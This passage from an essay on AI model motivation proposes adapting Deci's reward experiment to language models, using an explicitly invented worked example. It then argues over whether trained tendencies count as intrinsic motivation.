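| Intrinsic motivation | Puzzles fall below their usual share, if models resemble Deci's paid students | The model goes back to puzzles |

Intrinsic motivation and a training prior predict clearly different results only for the first reward, and that difference depends on an effect that is moderate and disputed even in people. If puzzles return to their usual share, a tester can't rule out intrinsic motivation. If they fall below it, the tester still has to rule out an implied instruction, since "the reward has ended" may suggest that the job is over.

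With a language model, a tester can run a version of Deci's experiment that avoids Calder and Staw's objection about tiredness. The tester gives two groups of runs the same transcript of 20 turns on puzzles, but adds lines about coins in only one group. Because both groups have the same amount of earlier work, neither boredom nor a tendency to continue the text can easily explain a difference between them.

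In an invented example with 300 runs per group, the model chooses puzzles after the coins stop in 45% of the rewarded runs, compared with 55% of the runs without coins. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 18. The tester then repeats the rewarded runs, adding to the final message that every activity remains open. If the rate rises to 54%, the original message probably caused the drop. If it stays near 45% with several such messages, the result looks more like Deci's.

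No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried this. Tagliabue and Dung kept their rewards in place until the session ended, and Nahum and colleagues promised rewards but did not deliver them.

### Whether a trained tendency can count as motivation

One objection to the table is that a tendency can be both a training prior and intrinsic motivation. A child whose parents read to her every evening may grow up to love books, and that love is real even though it has a cause. On this view, a tendency counts as motivation, whatever its origin, if it explains what a model chooses, how much effort it makes and how long it continues, across many situations.

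Nahum and colleagues take this functional position. They set inner experience aside, treat motivation as something that organises behaviour, and conclude that models "behave as if" they have it. Tagliabue and Dung similarly look for preferences by checking whether a model's statements match its choices. They accept that stricter accounts of preference might also require consciousness or a particular internal structure.

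The reply is that even if the origin doesn't matter, we still need to know what the tendency is directed at. Training also gave models tendencies that produce pages of emojis or endless conversions of hours into minutes. If every trained tendency is a motive, so are these, and the word "motive" no longer distinguishes an interest in puzzles from a loop. Someone who loves books will look for another library when the nearest one closes. A comparable tendency in a model should persist when the prompt is reworded and when the transcript is deleted, and should lead the model to try another route to the puzzles when the first is blocked.

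Deci counted motivation as intrinsic when there was no apparent outside reward. This criterion was useful for students, who could have been working for money. A language model usually receives no reward during a run, so almost everything it does without instructions would count as intrinsically motivated. A tester therefore also has to rule out that the model solves puzzles because the text suggests somebody wants them solved.

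A trained tendency that passes these tests can reasonably count as motivation in the functional sense, and it would help predict what the model does next. Passing would not show that the model enjoys puzzles. Psychologists rely on reported interest to infer enjoyment in people, but a model's reports can't yet support that inference if a tool that does nothing can change them.
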